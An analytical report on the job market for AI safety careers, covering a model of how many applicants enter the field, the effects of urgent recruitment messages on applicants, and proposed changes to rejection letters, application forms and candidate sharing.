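MacKinlay claims that even applicants who allow for displacement will keep entering long after the field has enough of them. For Alice, one more application is worthwhile if it adds at least $690 a year in expected gain, which is her burn rate times the discount rate, divided by 24. While she searches, the field loses the $18,000 a year she would otherwise donate. Because $690 is so much less than $18,000, he argues, people like Alice have an incentive to continue well past the point where their searches start to do net harm. In his very unequal example, about 178,000 people would apply, although the best number is 11,600.

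The $18,000 figure is an approximation that assumes a very long failed search. For a six-month search, MacKinlay's exact condition gives a social threshold of about $2,800, which makes the gap much smaller. His figure of 11,600 applicants appears to be based on that lower threshold.

More seriously, he compares the private cost of one application with the social cost of a whole search, which he does by assuming that each application has about the same chance of success as the entire search. If 1,000 people compete for 24 jobs, each has a 2.4% chance of getting one. If each application had that chance and everyone made 12, about 250 people would be hired for the 24 jobs.

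Measured the same way, a failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000 and costs the field $9,000 in lost donations, so she has a stronger reason to stop early than the field has for wanting her to stop. Recalculating the very unequal example with one overall chance of success per search puts the private stopping point below 1,000 applicants, well below the social optimum. With Alice's numbers, the model seems to predict too few applicants rather than far too many.

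Too many people could still apply for other reasons. They may overrate their chances, as the 2019 applicant did after hearing that the field was short of talent, or credit themselves with the full impact of a job that someone else would have done nearly as well. MacKinlay is also right that employers and advisers who encourage applications don't bear the burden when those applications fail, and he bases his recommendations to organisations on this.

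His social calculation also leaves out most of the costs that matter to applicants, including Alice's savings and any depression that might follow, because it counts only lost contributions to good causes. That is a defensible way to measure a field's output, but a poor way to decide how many people the field should encourage to quit their jobs. Adding Alice's $50,000 a year to the $18,000 in donations would cut the best pool size in the very unequal example from 11,600 to about 800.

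### What the assumptions leave out

The basic formula treats applications as independent, although MacKinlay warns that they aren't. An applicant whose skills don't suit one job probably won't suit a similar one. The uncertain applicant above, with an average chance of 5.5% per application, would have a 74% chance of at least one offer from 24 independent applications. Allowing for the possibility that they are a weak candidate for all 24 reduces this to 57%. SPAR's results for people who applied to several projects suggest that this correction applies to real applicants too.

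MacKinlay also assumes, incorrectly, that employers can see exactly how good each applicant would be. MATS compared applications with mentors' later ratings. If quality follows a bell curve, the results imply that selectors get roughly 30% to 60% of the improvement over random selection that perfect judges would get from the same pool. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the comparison covers only people who got in. Imperfect selection makes a huge pool less useful to the field, because an exceptional applicant may be rejected at the first stage. It also makes each rejection weaker evidence against the applicant, who should lower their estimate more slowly than the table suggests.

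Distress is easy to add to the formula but hard to measure. In the second example, each application costs $2,500 in burn rate. If a rejection feels as bad as losing another $2,500, the break-even chance doubles, to about 1.7% with long timelines and 5.6% with short ones. For Chapman, who never hesitated to apply again, the adjustment might be close to zero. For the commenter whose depression worsened during seven months of rejections, no plausible sum would be large enough, and it would make more sense to let their health limit the search than to put a dollar value on it.

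The assumption that people can return to their old job at once is also optimistic. Suppose a failed search in the second example leads to three more months without work, at a cost of $15,000. With short timelines, the break-even chance then rises from 2.8% to about 3.8%. The length of the runway now matters too, because the applicant bears this cost only if the search fails.

On the other hand, MacKinlay leaves out what people gain by trying. If a year of projects and courses adds skills worth $20,000 to other employers, the net burn rate falls from $60,000 to $40,000 and the break-even chance falls by a third. The search may also raise p, as Chapman's seems to have done by earning him references. The cost is then partly an investment, but only for applicants who spend the time on things that someone will later value, rather than on filling in the same forms for another year.

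## How urgent recruitment messages affect applicants

Whether it is worth continuing to look for AI safety work depends on an applicant's chances of finding it. Newcomers get much of their sense of those chances from organisations that want more people to apply. In 2025 and 2026, these organisations mostly told newcomers that there may be little time left and that the field badly needs people.

### The messages

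80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains why it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The organization thought AGI could plausibly arrive within ten years, and that people had limited time to influence it before governments settled the laws and norms.

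80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd turned this into career advice in *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. He considers an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 likely enough to act on, and tells readers that "hundreds of jobs" could help, most of them non-technical. He says people with some work experience should typically spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then apply.

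Todd was even more urgent in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026. He had been shocked to hear forecasters with good track records give a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that same year. One section of the transcript is titled "How to break into AI safety in three months", and Todd said he had seen lots of people make dramatic career changes within months. He also said this wasn't easy, many of the jobs were very competitive, and most people shouldn't act as if it were "three years or nothing".

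BlueDot Impact recruits more bluntly. In November 2026, its home page invited visitors to "Build a career in AI safety, fast". *The Bridge*, its page about grants for career changers, describes getting the right people "to go all-in" as the field's biggest bottleneck. In spring 2026, *Inside Pivotal*, from BlueDot and the London fellowship Pivotal Research, advertised a session on the "fastest credible path" into research. BlueDot also encourages people who aren't sure they qualify. Its *Rapid Grants* includes the line "If in doubt, apply", and people without a sample of AI safety work can still seek one of BlueDot's larger grants.

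An older version of the message was that EA was "talent-constrained", meaning that a lack of suitable people held organisations back more than a lack of money. One participant in a later forum discussion traced much of this claim to surveys by 80,000 Hours around 2017. agent18 got the same impression from years of reading 80,000 Hours, and in *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* quotes an EA applicant's parody of the message. In the parody, people hear that their old ideas for doing good probably weren't that great and that donating is mostly ruled out, but that "we really, really need people working on these things". Someone who believed all of this could help only if an employer hired them. Todd now recommends donating, so this part of the message has improved.

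### The panel of 22 May 2026

The invitation to BlueDot Impact's online panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists* described generalists as the field's biggest talent bottleneck, because research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants while other vacancies often attract only a few. But BlueDot also warned that the bar was high and that hiring depended mostly on referrals and familiarity with the community.

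One of the panellists ran the Generator Residency, a new Berkeley programme for generalists. It had planned to take 15 to 30 people and had closed applications less than four weeks earlier, so some of the audience had just received rejections.

A student who helps run an AI safety club in Los Angeles attended the panel and described frustration in the chat. Some attendees, including many the residency had rejected, couldn't see how recruiters could be so short of people and still so selective. Many were mid-career professionals, and the first answers, about showing previous work on AI safety, didn't help them much. The panellists then advised applicants to produce visible work instead of "LinkedIn slop" and to show that they took the risk of extinction seriously. The student thought this was good advice for beating other applicants, but that it didn't explain why there were so few places.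 Some people were still unhappy when the hour ended.

This is one person's account, and people who complain in a chat aren't a representative sample. The person might have been just as upset about the rejections without the panel invitation, but the contradiction they noticed still needs an explanation.

### Too few people and too many applicants

Recruiters who report a talent shortage and applicants who report heavy competition can both be right. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, the April 2026 announcement of the residency, non-research vacancies often get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. These are commitment to the mission, a good understanding of AI safety and general competence. If 300 people apply for one job and five qualify, the employer has few candidates to choose from, even though each applicant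 is competing with 299 others.

The figure comes from the organisers' own hiring, conversations with about 30 senior people, and anecdotes from organisations they chose not to name. It's informative about employers' experience, but outsiders can't check whether the other 295 couldn't do the work.

The size of the shortage also depends on what employers require. The residency's organisers think experienced outsiders can usually handle finance, law or human resources, but that programme managers need to know the field well. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. If they are right, employers could make some of the 295 suitable with a little training. Someone who runs a career bootcamp said they were surprised to hear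 of a shortage of experienced people, because their course had relatively many.

The wider EA job market has the same problem. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (July 2025), Ball reported applying for about 25 EA jobs since January. Most had attracted 300 to 400 applicants, and one had attracted more than 1,200. Ball worried that repeated calls to consider an impactful career could start to look "pyramid-schemey" if the movement couldn't employ the people it attracted. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the problems the movement works on still lacked talent, even if the movement itself had enough.

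That is probably true, but people can only apply for jobs that exist. 80,000 Hours' job board manager has also pointed out that many organisations lack the managers to take on more people. A critic compared this to a restaurant that advertises its tacos across the city and runs out after 50 customers. The work may be as valuable as promised, but people who put effort into applying and are turned away probably won't try again.

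One of the few relevant numbers comes from animal advocacy. A careers service told Ball that employers had re-advertised 18% of the high-impact jobs it listed between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of the others. This suggests employers struggled to fill some posts. But the service defined high-impact jobs partly by whether they needed scarce skills, so some of the difference follows from the definition.

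### Expecting better odds

The best-supported worry is that urgent recruitment messages make people overestimate their chances. The 2019 applicant blamed much of what went wrong that year on a belief in the talent shortage, and some of the frustration at the panel seems to come from the same belief.

Applicants who read "three months" could easily form a similar belief now. The *Roadmap* gives a much longer timeline for a typical technical career change. Chapman's search also took far more than Todd's 20 to 200 hours, although Todd's figure covers only the time before someone starts applying.

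BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, which means that three-quarters don't. Its home page doesn't define an impactful role, and some of these graduates would have found one anyway. The figure therefore doesn't show that a 25- to 40-hour course gives someone a one-in-four chance of a job, though a reader might take it that way.

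Advertisements that encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement may have a similar effect. One jobseeker on LessWrong called this "fake inclusivity" when these applicants' real chance is below 1%. The harm depends on how demanding the application is. BlueDot's small grants take about 15 minutes to apply for, and applicants hear back in about five days, so they lose very little by trying. People encouraged in the same way to apply for the Oxford fellowship would lose much more, since that application took the 2019 applicant 50 hours.

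People can overrate their chances even without recruitment messages. Someone with excellent grades has usually got most of what they applied for, and the 2019 applicant had also heard encouragement from insiders in person. Others underrate their chances. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who believed in 2023 that every AI safety job was extremely competitive and would take years to qualify for, but who found one three months after quitting. Nobody seems to have asked applicants to estimate their odds before they started, so the evidence consists of what people remember believing.

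### Quitting too early

The clearest testimony about pressure to quit comes from replies to a LessWrong post. The post advised people with short timelines, savings and a string of rejections to stop concentrating on applications and start doing useful work unpaid. One commenter agreed with the advice but had seen people "get pressured into quitting their work or studies" and made to feel uncommitted if they refused. For some of them, quitting would have put their whole family in financial trouble. The commenter also had short timelines, but wanted to be able to feed their family.

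Another person in the thread had worked full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary and had spent most of their savings. They found this acceptable because they expected not to need money after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything. With short timelines, a job search needs better odds of success to be worthwhile, but savings can also seem nearly worthless, so people may be willing to spend them on a search with poor odds. If AI takes 20 years longer than expected, they will need that money.

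80,000 Hours is more careful than this. In the primer, Todd asks whether readers should drop everything, and answers that valuable opportunities will probably continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives. He therefore thinks spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile, and gives finishing college as an example of a useful detour. He also tells everyone to have a backup plan.

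Todd made a related argument in the interview. Someone with ten years in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times more than a new graduate, but if AGI comes early, problems may be more neglected and each person's work more valuable. He therefore advised people to aim for the year when they can contribute most, given their growing ability and the shrinking value of extra help. For most students, that year is later than the earliest plausible date, so dropping out in response to the interview would go against much of his advice.

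Some students drop out anyway. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022) was written by a student who was leaving Stanford after about a year of taking AI risk seriously, and who gave short timelines as part of the reason. But the post describes a personal conviction and doesn't mention anyone telling the student to leave.

BlueDot encourages people more directly to leave their jobs, but it also pays some of them to do it. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 84 career transition grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000 each. The funder Coefficient Giving describes Alexandra Souly, a Microsoft engineer who recognised the urgency of AI safety after a BlueDot course. Coefficient Giving's grant let her quit and paid for a master's degree. An urgent message probably does little financial harm to someone with such support. But BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so most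 people who hear the message can't count on a grant.

Todd also tells readers that five years spent learning about AI most likely won't set them back. This is reasonable for someone who has a job during those years, but less reassuring for someone who spends two of them searching full time and then has to explain the gap to other employers.

The testimony about pressure is second-hand, and the commenter didn't say who applied the pressure or how many people they had seen give in to it. Judging by 80,000 Hours' published advice, more of it may come from friends and colleagues than from careers organisations. Some people also want to leave their jobs for other reasons. The Canadian developer was burnt out and the aviation professional could no longer bear to stay. For people like them, an urgent cause may mainly provide a respectable reason to leave.

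### Feeling guilty about rejection

After a rejection, someone who believes AI safety is probably the most useful thing they could do may feel they have let other people down. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* described this as a trap made of two beliefs. The first is that the world will burn unless somebody solves the problem, which makes a day off or a different career feel like a betrayal. The second is that the person isn't good enough to solve it. Recruitment messages can reinforce the first belief, and a rejection can seem to confirm the second.

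The commenter's description is convincing and fits what Eld observed in therapy clients. But the commenter was describing a general state of mind rather than their own reaction to a rejection, and wrote in 2022, well before the current messages. People with a demanding sense of duty probably feel guilty about many things, and EA attracts such people. Greenberg's respondents, who had jobs, often felt guilty too.

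Many people in the field reject the idea that anyone owes it their career. The person who had worked unpaid for five years compared the work to saving a drowning child, and wrote that you don't have to dive in to be a moral person. But it's easy to imply the opposite by accident. One reader suggested that rejection emails link to the post about unpaid work, to encourage people to start their own projects. Someone objected that an applicant could read this as "we won't fund you, so do it for free", which might feel insulting or exploitative. The first reader agreed that the email would have to make clear that it asked only for what suited the person's situation.

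### Finding it hard to stop

In the primer, Todd advises people who get no offers to ask others in the field how to improve their position over the next 3 to 12 months, and then to do it. In the interview, he suggests spending one or two years learning a useful skill. He also suggests donating, correcting misconceptions online or helping to build political support for a pause in AI development. Each suggestion is sensible, but someone who feels obliged to follow all of them will always have more to do.

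In the 2022 discussion, a former AI safety researcher said they were glad to have given up and now had a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning. One commenter thanked them for trying, told them not to feel any pressure, and then suggested three other ways to get involved.

This is weak evidence that urgent messages keep people searching. Todd also writes that some people should work on issues other than AI. The alternatives he suggests, such as donating, may even make it easier to stop applying, since people who choose them don't have to feel that they have abandoned the cause. The musicians Dobrow studied persisted against poor odds without a recruitment campaign, and an applicant who has just reached a final interview has an obvious reason to try again.

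If urgent recruitment messages make some people persist for too long, they evidently don't have that effect on everyone, because many people stop very quickly. The student from Los Angeles had a friend who spent more than two hours applying for the club's introductory course, was turned down and lost all interest in AI safety. The student's sister asked 80,000 Hours for a careers call, was refused and had no further involvement with the movement.

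### Should anyone tell people not to try?

The 2022 discussion was mainly about discouraging messages, which also do harm. The Stanford student complained that the community treats ability as fixed and tells people after a year or so whether they are good enough to stay. The student thought such hints were probably a significant cause of burnout.

The former researcher disagreed. They had been below the standard and wished they had given up earlier. They suspected they would have been better off if AI safety resources had included the advice "don't even try" for people at their level, but they weren't sure they would have believed it. They also wanted career guides written to put the reader's interests first, as guides to ordinary jobs are, because the existing ones were also written to serve the interests of the whole EA project.

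Another commenter read 80,000 Hours in 2017 and concluded that they were obviously unqualified for alignment work, but was glad to have ignored that impression. A third had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when a senior member of the community told them they were probably not smart enough. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and two years later the person who had discouraged them admitted being wrong. The commenter added that they hadn't yet done much impressive alignment research.

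All three judged the advice by how things turned out for them, so their stories can't show which kind of advice is right more often. That depends on how well anyone can predict a newcomer's ability. MATS compared applications with fellows' later ratings, and the results suggest that an application form helps selectors predict ability somewhat, but not well enough to justify telling a beginner to give up for good.

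One participant proposed looking at motivation instead. The participant was happy for people excited about alignment to keep trying even if they weren't yet good enough, because they might improve and would enjoy the work meanwhile. The participant worried more about people who acted from a vague sense of obligation. This distinction seems useful, and Möhn is a good example of someone who acted from obligation.

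Broad invitations also help people who underrate themselves. Bella, who has run hiring rounds at 80,000 Hours, told Ball that some people rule themselves out even when they might be an excellent fit, and that women and people from ethnic minorities are much more likely to do so. Bella was often most excited about candidates with good judgement and organisational skills, which are hard to specify in an advertisement, and she feared discouraging language would put them off. But Ball, a woman from an ethnic minority, thought people who doubt their fit may be the best judges of it. Neither had data on how many good candidates broad invitations attract.

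Employers have another reason to want a large pool if the best candidate is much better than the next. In a survey quoted in the same discussion, EA leaders valued the difference between their first and second choices at a median of $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. Ball gave this little weight because only seven people had answered. Another commenter calculated that, taken literally, such answers imply that an employer would be about as happy with the first choice working two-thirds of the hours as with the second choice working full time, at the same salary. The commenter also doubted that repeating the hiring process would produce the same first choice. Leaders who overestimate the difference will also overestimate the benefit of attracting another hundred applicants.

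Toning down the urgency would also have drawbacks. The sense of high stakes that makes people anxious also motivates them, and without it Souly might still be at Microsoft. Todd finds the problem less stressful when he is doing his part, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview. Recruiters who sincerely believe that time is short can hardly leave that out. But they can also give people realistic odds, which would address the best-supported of these worries without hiding anything.

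### How to test the effect

No study appears to have isolated the effect of urgent recruitment messages on applicants. Comparing applicants before and after 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in April 2025 wouldn't isolate it either, because AI advanced and competition for places grew over the same period.

An experiment could separate these causes. BlueDot or 80,000 Hours could randomly send newcomers one of four accurate welcome emails. Two would emphasise short timelines and two wouldn't. One email in each pair would also include the number of applicants for recent vacancies and the usual length of a job search. Researchers would immediately ask all recipients how likely they thought they were to find a role within a year. Over the next 18 months, they would record applications, hours spent, savings used, decisions to leave a job or degree, job offers, and distress on a standard questionnaire.

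The researchers would need to compare everyone who got each email, including people who never applied. Looking only at rejected applicants could mislead them, because an urgent email might change who applies. They would also have to work hard to keep in touch with people who gave up, perhaps by paying them to answer.

Suppose 10% of people leave a job or degree during the study after a calm email and 15% after an urgent one. The study would need about 1,360 people, split evenly between the two emails, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. BlueDot's courses probably attract enough people for this. The result would understate the total effect of urgent messages, because people who got the calm email would still hear about short timelines from podcasts and friends.

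The experiment should also measure the benefits. If researchers paid everyone to take the same short work test at the start, they could see whether the applicant numbers mostly discouraged people with little chance of success or also discouraged some of the field's best candidates.

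## Changes proposed for employers and training programmes

Employers and training programmes decide how long an application takes, what they tell rejected applicants, and whether anyone else learns about the strong ones. Most of the proposed changes come from applicants, and several programmes have adopted some of them. No programme appears to have published evidence that a change reduced distress, saved applicants money or kept more of them in the field.

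### Four kinds of rejected applicant

In 2026, an organiser at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub collected rejection letters that the organiser and several colleagues had received, and looked for common features with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The collection grew to 26 organisations. Many sent the same letter to everyone they rejected, although these people need different things next:

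| Type | Who they are | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Good enough, but the programme is full | A waiting list or an introduction elsewhere |
| Needs upskilling | Promising, but short of knowledge or experience | An easier programme |
| Wrong stream | Suited to another track, or overqualified | A programme in that track, or a job |
| Long shot | Probably not a good fit even after training | A standard letter with general resources |

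To work out where to send people, the organiser arranged programmes in a grid by track and by how ready an applicant needs to be. These are some of the entries:

| Readiness | Technical | Policy | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: highly competitive | MATS, Astra | Horizon, IAPS | Incubators for new organisations |
| 2: first mentored project | SPAR, ERA | GovAI | Generator Residency |
| 1: foundations | BlueDot's alignment course | BlueDot's governance course | Lateral Workshop |
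| 0: open to anyone | Hackathons, self-study | Public consultations | Writing online, local events |

The grid improves on a single ladder, because someone suited to policy work gains little from climbing a technical one. But the organiser filled it in with Claude's help and admitted that the placements were rough. One commenter thought it was wild to put SPAR and ERA in the same box. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) put the chance of an offer at around 18% for SPAR and 1% for ERA. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals, is in a row the organiser labelled "low bar", but it rejected most of its 700 or more applicants. Applicants redirected to a lower row could easily be rejected there too.

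ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps, has seven versions of its rejection letter, the most in the collection. It invites overqualified people to apply as teachers, puts those who narrowly missed a place on a waiting list, and directs people who applied to the wrong stream to a better one. The versions share a structure, so most of the work is writing them once, but a reviewer still has to choose one for each applicant.

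MATS varies its rejection letter by the stage an applicant reached. One of the organiser's colleagues reached the third stage and received long comments on their work test, with resources chosen for their project. A language model had generated much of this feedback. Lateral tells its top rejected applicants that they were close, which helps them decide whether to try again. MARS writes to rejected applicants again about a month later with more information and encouragement.

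The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people for technology policy work in Washington, makes the most generous offer. The best rejected applicants to its Career Accelerator get an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington, $400 of credit for application reviews and a place on its talent lists. This replaces some of the contacts and help the programme would have given them. Few organisations could afford it, and the organiser's cheaper idea, a convention for applicants who were narrowly rejected, has not been put into practice.

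For programmes with less time, *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* provides two free letters, one for applicants who came close and one for those who had little chance, which the organiser plans to use in Lisbon. In the second letter, the programme asks applicants not to read too much into the decision and encourages them to apply again. This is kind, but applicants with very poor chances would not learn that from the letter.

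MATS rejects about 2,000 people per round, so it could send a tailored letter to a random half of them and compare what the two groups do next. More reapplications wouldn't necessarily mean the letters had worked, since a good letter should lead some people to stop applying.

### "Reapply next time"

Almost every letter in the collection advised people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. Applying again is good advice for people who were nearly accepted. At SPAR, different mentors choose in each round, so the same person can get a different result. Returning applicants also do better at MATS, but MATS rated their materials higher on average, which means that many of them were stronger candidates.

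The advice is much less useful when nothing has changed. A person in the wrong stream can improve for a year and still apply to the wrong programme.

Recommending an introductory course has a similar problem, because people who apply for competitive fellowships have usually heard of BlueDot, and some have taken all its courses. Being told to "just do BlueDot" after every rejection leaves them feeling stuck at the start, with no idea what to do next. Programmes could avoid some of this fairly easily, because application forms often ask which courses people have taken, and software could leave those courses out of the recommendations.

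Many rejection letters also include advice to publish some work, which is sensible for people who have the skills to do it. One person applied to a machine-learning training programme because they didn't yet know how to build AI safety projects. In its rejection letter, the programme pointed out their sparse GitHub page and suggested filling it with such projects.

### Feedback by stage

Suppose 1,000 people apply for one job, 100 of them take a work test and 20 become finalists. Ten minutes of individual feedback for each of the 999 rejected applicants would take about 167 staff hours. The employer could instead send a group letter to the 900 people rejected on their application forms, spend ten minutes on feedback for each of the 80 rejected after the test, and spend half an hour on each of the 19 unsuccessful finalists. That would take about 23 hours and give the most feedback to the people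 who had put in the most work.

Lateral has published a group letter of this kind. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob explained that most unsuccessful applicants hadn't absorbed the field's priorities, and that nearly everyone who described those priorities clearly got an interview. This is far more specific than the praise many applicants receive, but it also makes the criterion easier to game. Jacob had already noticed people trying to guess the "correct" answers.

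Individual feedback also carries a legal risk. A commenter with experience of high-volume recruitment warned that, in some countries, careless feedback could reveal unlawful discrimination. The commenter suggested that employers describe what strong and weak answers to a work test contained, so that candidates could compare their own. This avoids commenting on individuals, though it wouldn't protect an employer whose criteria were discriminatory.

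Feedback can also be wrong. Jacob acknowledged that Lateral had surely misread a handful of applicants. Since applications predict fellows' later performance poorly, a confident explanation of someone's weaknesses could lead them to fix the wrong thing. In *On failing to get EA jobs*, the pseudonymous applicant Ávila asked for about one sentence on the main reason for a rejection, sent only to applicants who opt in. That length seems reasonable, given how little selectors know.

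Even one sentence of explanation in a rejection email could expose a mistake. SPAR's email told yeedrag that every project had turned them down. Two mentors then asked whether yeedrag had got in and were surprised to hear about the rejection. After speaking to Kairos, which runs SPAR, yeedrag received an offer.

### What a shorter first form saves

Suppose the first form in the same example takes three hours, the work test takes five and the final stage takes ten. The applicants spend 3,000 hours on forms, 500 on tests and 200 on the final stage, or 3,700 hours altogether. Replacing the three-hour form with a 15-minute one could save most of that time, but the result depends on how many people then have to complete the rest of the long form:

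| First stage | Total hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour form for all 1,000 | 3,700 | – |
| 15-minute form only | 950 | 2,750 |
| 15-minute form, then 300 people complete the rest | 1,775 | 1,925 |
| 15-minute form, then 900 people complete the rest | 3,425 | 275 |
| 2,000 people fill in the 15-minute form, then 300 complete the rest | 2,025 | 1,675 |

The second row is optimistic, because it assumes that an employer can pick the right 100 people from 15 minutes of answers. The fourth row could also happen. In summer 2026, MATS passed 90% of applicants at its first screen, and a short form saves little time if almost everyone goes on to the long one. In the last row, the easier form attracts twice as many applicants. Applicants still spend fewer hours in total, but the number of rejections rises from 999 to 1,999.

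Forms this short already exist. The first application for one policy workshop took about 15 minutes, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026). One jobseeker on LessWrong proposed that employers also stop asking for a CV at this stage, so that applicants don't spend an evening tailoring one.

Shortening an application by an hour can make it worth submitting. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* includes a calculator and the example of a professional who values their time at £60 an hour. The fellowship is worth £17,500 to them, mostly in career benefits and impact, but they would give up £16,000 of income. With a 10% chance of success, their expected gain is £150, plus £10 for what they learn by applying. Applying is therefore worthwhile if it takes two hours (£120 of their time) but not three (£180). Pivotal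 shortened its form for summer 2026 after doing this exercise. The main part should now take most people less than an hour. Each mentor's section should take 15 to 30 minutes, whereas some used to take 90.

A short first form does little for applicants who narrowly miss out, because they still complete every later stage. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an application for autumn 2026 that took 35 to 40 hours, only two of them on the first form. More than half of the total went on essays for nine groups of mentors. To help these applicants, programmes would have to shorten or remove later stages.

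The coding test at MATS is an obvious candidate for change, since scores barely predicted mentors' later ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports scores for 924 applicants in one cohort, who would have spent about 1,850 hours on the test if each took two hours, as yeedrag did. The test may have screened out some very weak applicants, but MATS's analysis recommended dropping it or giving it less weight for autumn 2026. Applicants that autumn took a different coding test, which focused on evaluating the output of language models.

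Short deadlines also make applying harder, especially for people with jobs. MATS gave autumn applicants about a week for the tests and essays. A former fellow proposed in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* that programmes announce every stage in advance and allow two weekends for each round of interviews. Otherwise, programmes partly select for people with free time. These changes would burden programmes very little and make it easier for people to apply without leaving their jobs.

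### Paid work tests

Many employers already pay for work tests. Horizon limited the test for its 2025 Career Accelerator to three hours, paid candidates for it and graded application materials without seeing names. Payment makes it easier for people without savings to continue, but they still have to give up an evening or a day of annual leave to take the test.

The objection to paying for tests is that, at the $57 an hour that Chapman averaged, all 100 five-hour tests in the example would cost $28,500, which is a lot for a small charity. But that cost also gives the employer a good reason to test 30 people instead of 100.

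Some employers instead begin with an unpaid test. One jobseeker described a process that replaced the cover letter with a work test and a short video, and only 47% of applicants submitted the test. This leaves the employer with fewer applications to read, but the applicants who drop out may be the busiest rather than the weakest.

### Published odds and real requirements

Publishing applicant numbers takes little effort and would correct some of the false hopes that recruitment messages can encourage. Pivotal now tells people that it accepts about 3% of applicants. Without official figures, people rely on rumour. According to a comment on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, an applicant rejected by ERA after a recorded video interview had heard that over 3,000 people applied for 30 places.

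An average acceptance rate can still be misleading. One applicant told Pivotal that chances are probably very uneven, with a few people likely to get in and most having almost no hope. For example, if only one applicant in five were competitive, an average of 3.5% would mean a 17.5% chance for each competitive applicant and none for the rest.

Pivotal worries that low odds might also put off strong candidates who doubt themselves. It advises people who get "Don't apply" from the calculator but feel that this is wrong to apply anyway, and people who get "Apply" but feel unsure to trust the numbers. Pivotal does describe one person who probably shouldn't apply, but its advice leans heavily towards applying, and it benefits from a large pool of applicants.

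Ávila, who had 18 rejections at the time of writing, wanted employers to publish their real requirements too. Some say that no degree is necessary and then mostly hire people with PhDs. Commenters replied that publishing what share of successful applicants have PhDs could wrongly suggest that the employer wants a PhD. Suppose 2% of applicants succeed, and just over half of the successful ones have PhDs. If just over half of all applicants have PhDs, people with and without PhDs each have about a 2% chance. If only 11% of applicants have PhDs, people with a PhD have about a 10% chance and people without one have about a 1% chance.

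Success rates for each group are more informative than a profile of successful applicants, but they can still discourage someone who learned the necessary skills without a PhD. Rules on citizenship, visas and location don't have this problem, and employers could state them at the top of the advert.

### One application for several employers

In late 2025, an applicant for operations jobs found at least five AI-related organisations hiring for similar posts at once. Their forms asked much the same questions with different word limits. *What happens after the career advice* estimates that 300 people spending half an hour on each of five such forms would spend 750 hours in total. It proposes a shared profile that candidates would fill in once, perhaps with a record of how far they got in other hiring rounds and brief comments on their work tests.

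People in EA have proposed something like this since at least 2022, but nobody has built it in full. A small version already works. Astra accepts the coding score and references that applicants submit to MATS, which saved yeedrag two hours. The US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship went much further, with a single assessment that every federal agency recognised, but those agencies were all part of one employer.

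Abraham Rowe, who had explored a common application with a funder, explained in a comment why it is hard. About 20 organisations said they would use one, at least for operations jobs. Rowe estimated that a version with screening would save organisations 500 to 1,350 staff hours a year, and a simple form perhaps half that. But running it well would take more hours than it saved. Organisations would still want to do their own recruiting, and an easier process would bring in more applications.

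Rowe's comparison leaves out applicants' time. At 150 hours per vacancy, applicants for 50 operations jobs spend 7,500 hours on first forms. If a shared form halved this, they would save 3,750 hours, far more than the staff savings. The project could therefore be worthwhile overall even if it isn't worthwhile for the organisations that would have to run it.

A shared system also creates new risks for applicants. Organisations told Rowe that they feared a single point of failure, and Ávila didn't want one bad work test to affect every later application. Ávila would agree to share a CV for up to a year, but not test results or evaluations, a choice that most consent boxes don't offer.

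### Passing on near misses

Many forms already ask for permission to share an application with other employers. The operations applicant always gave it and never heard from anyone as a result, though another jobseeker had been invited to apply for jobs this way. Rowe gets three to five requests for candidates a month and usually refers runners-up who have agreed to be referred. This sharing happens mostly between people who know each other, and candidates can't see it.

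Recruitment is also slow. Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, described finding candidates for Frame, a fellowship for communicators, by asking a contact at another organisation for its list, searching it by hand and exporting the names. These candidates then had to answer similar questions again.

High Impact Professionals, a careers organisation, has a simpler system. Employers send their finalists a private link, which they can use to add themselves to a directory if they wish. The employer doesn't hand over any personal data, which avoids much of the data-protection problem. Friedrich (2025), in *More Sharing of Top Candidates*, counted over 200 people from more than 40 organisations in the directory, but knew of no resulting hires. It is too early to call this a failure, because most people had joined that year and news of hires can take months to arrive.

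Larger efforts are under way at Kairos and Constellation. A commenter told Singh that Kairos was piloting a shared database called Talent Commons. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, so a lack of money is unlikely to stop the project. Constellation, which runs Astra, advertised for people to review more than 10,000 applications and match the best candidates with safety organisations (*Talent Fellows / Contractors*).

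Programmes could also give applicants who narrowly miss a place a recommendation letter to use elsewhere. The former MATS fellow's draft letter describes the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, explains why they didn't receive an offer and recommends that other programmes fast-track them. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so writing a letter for each of them would take about 32 hours at half an hour per letter. But the letters would have little value until other programmes accept them, and the former fellow thought only MATS, Astra and Anthropic were big enough to start the practice.

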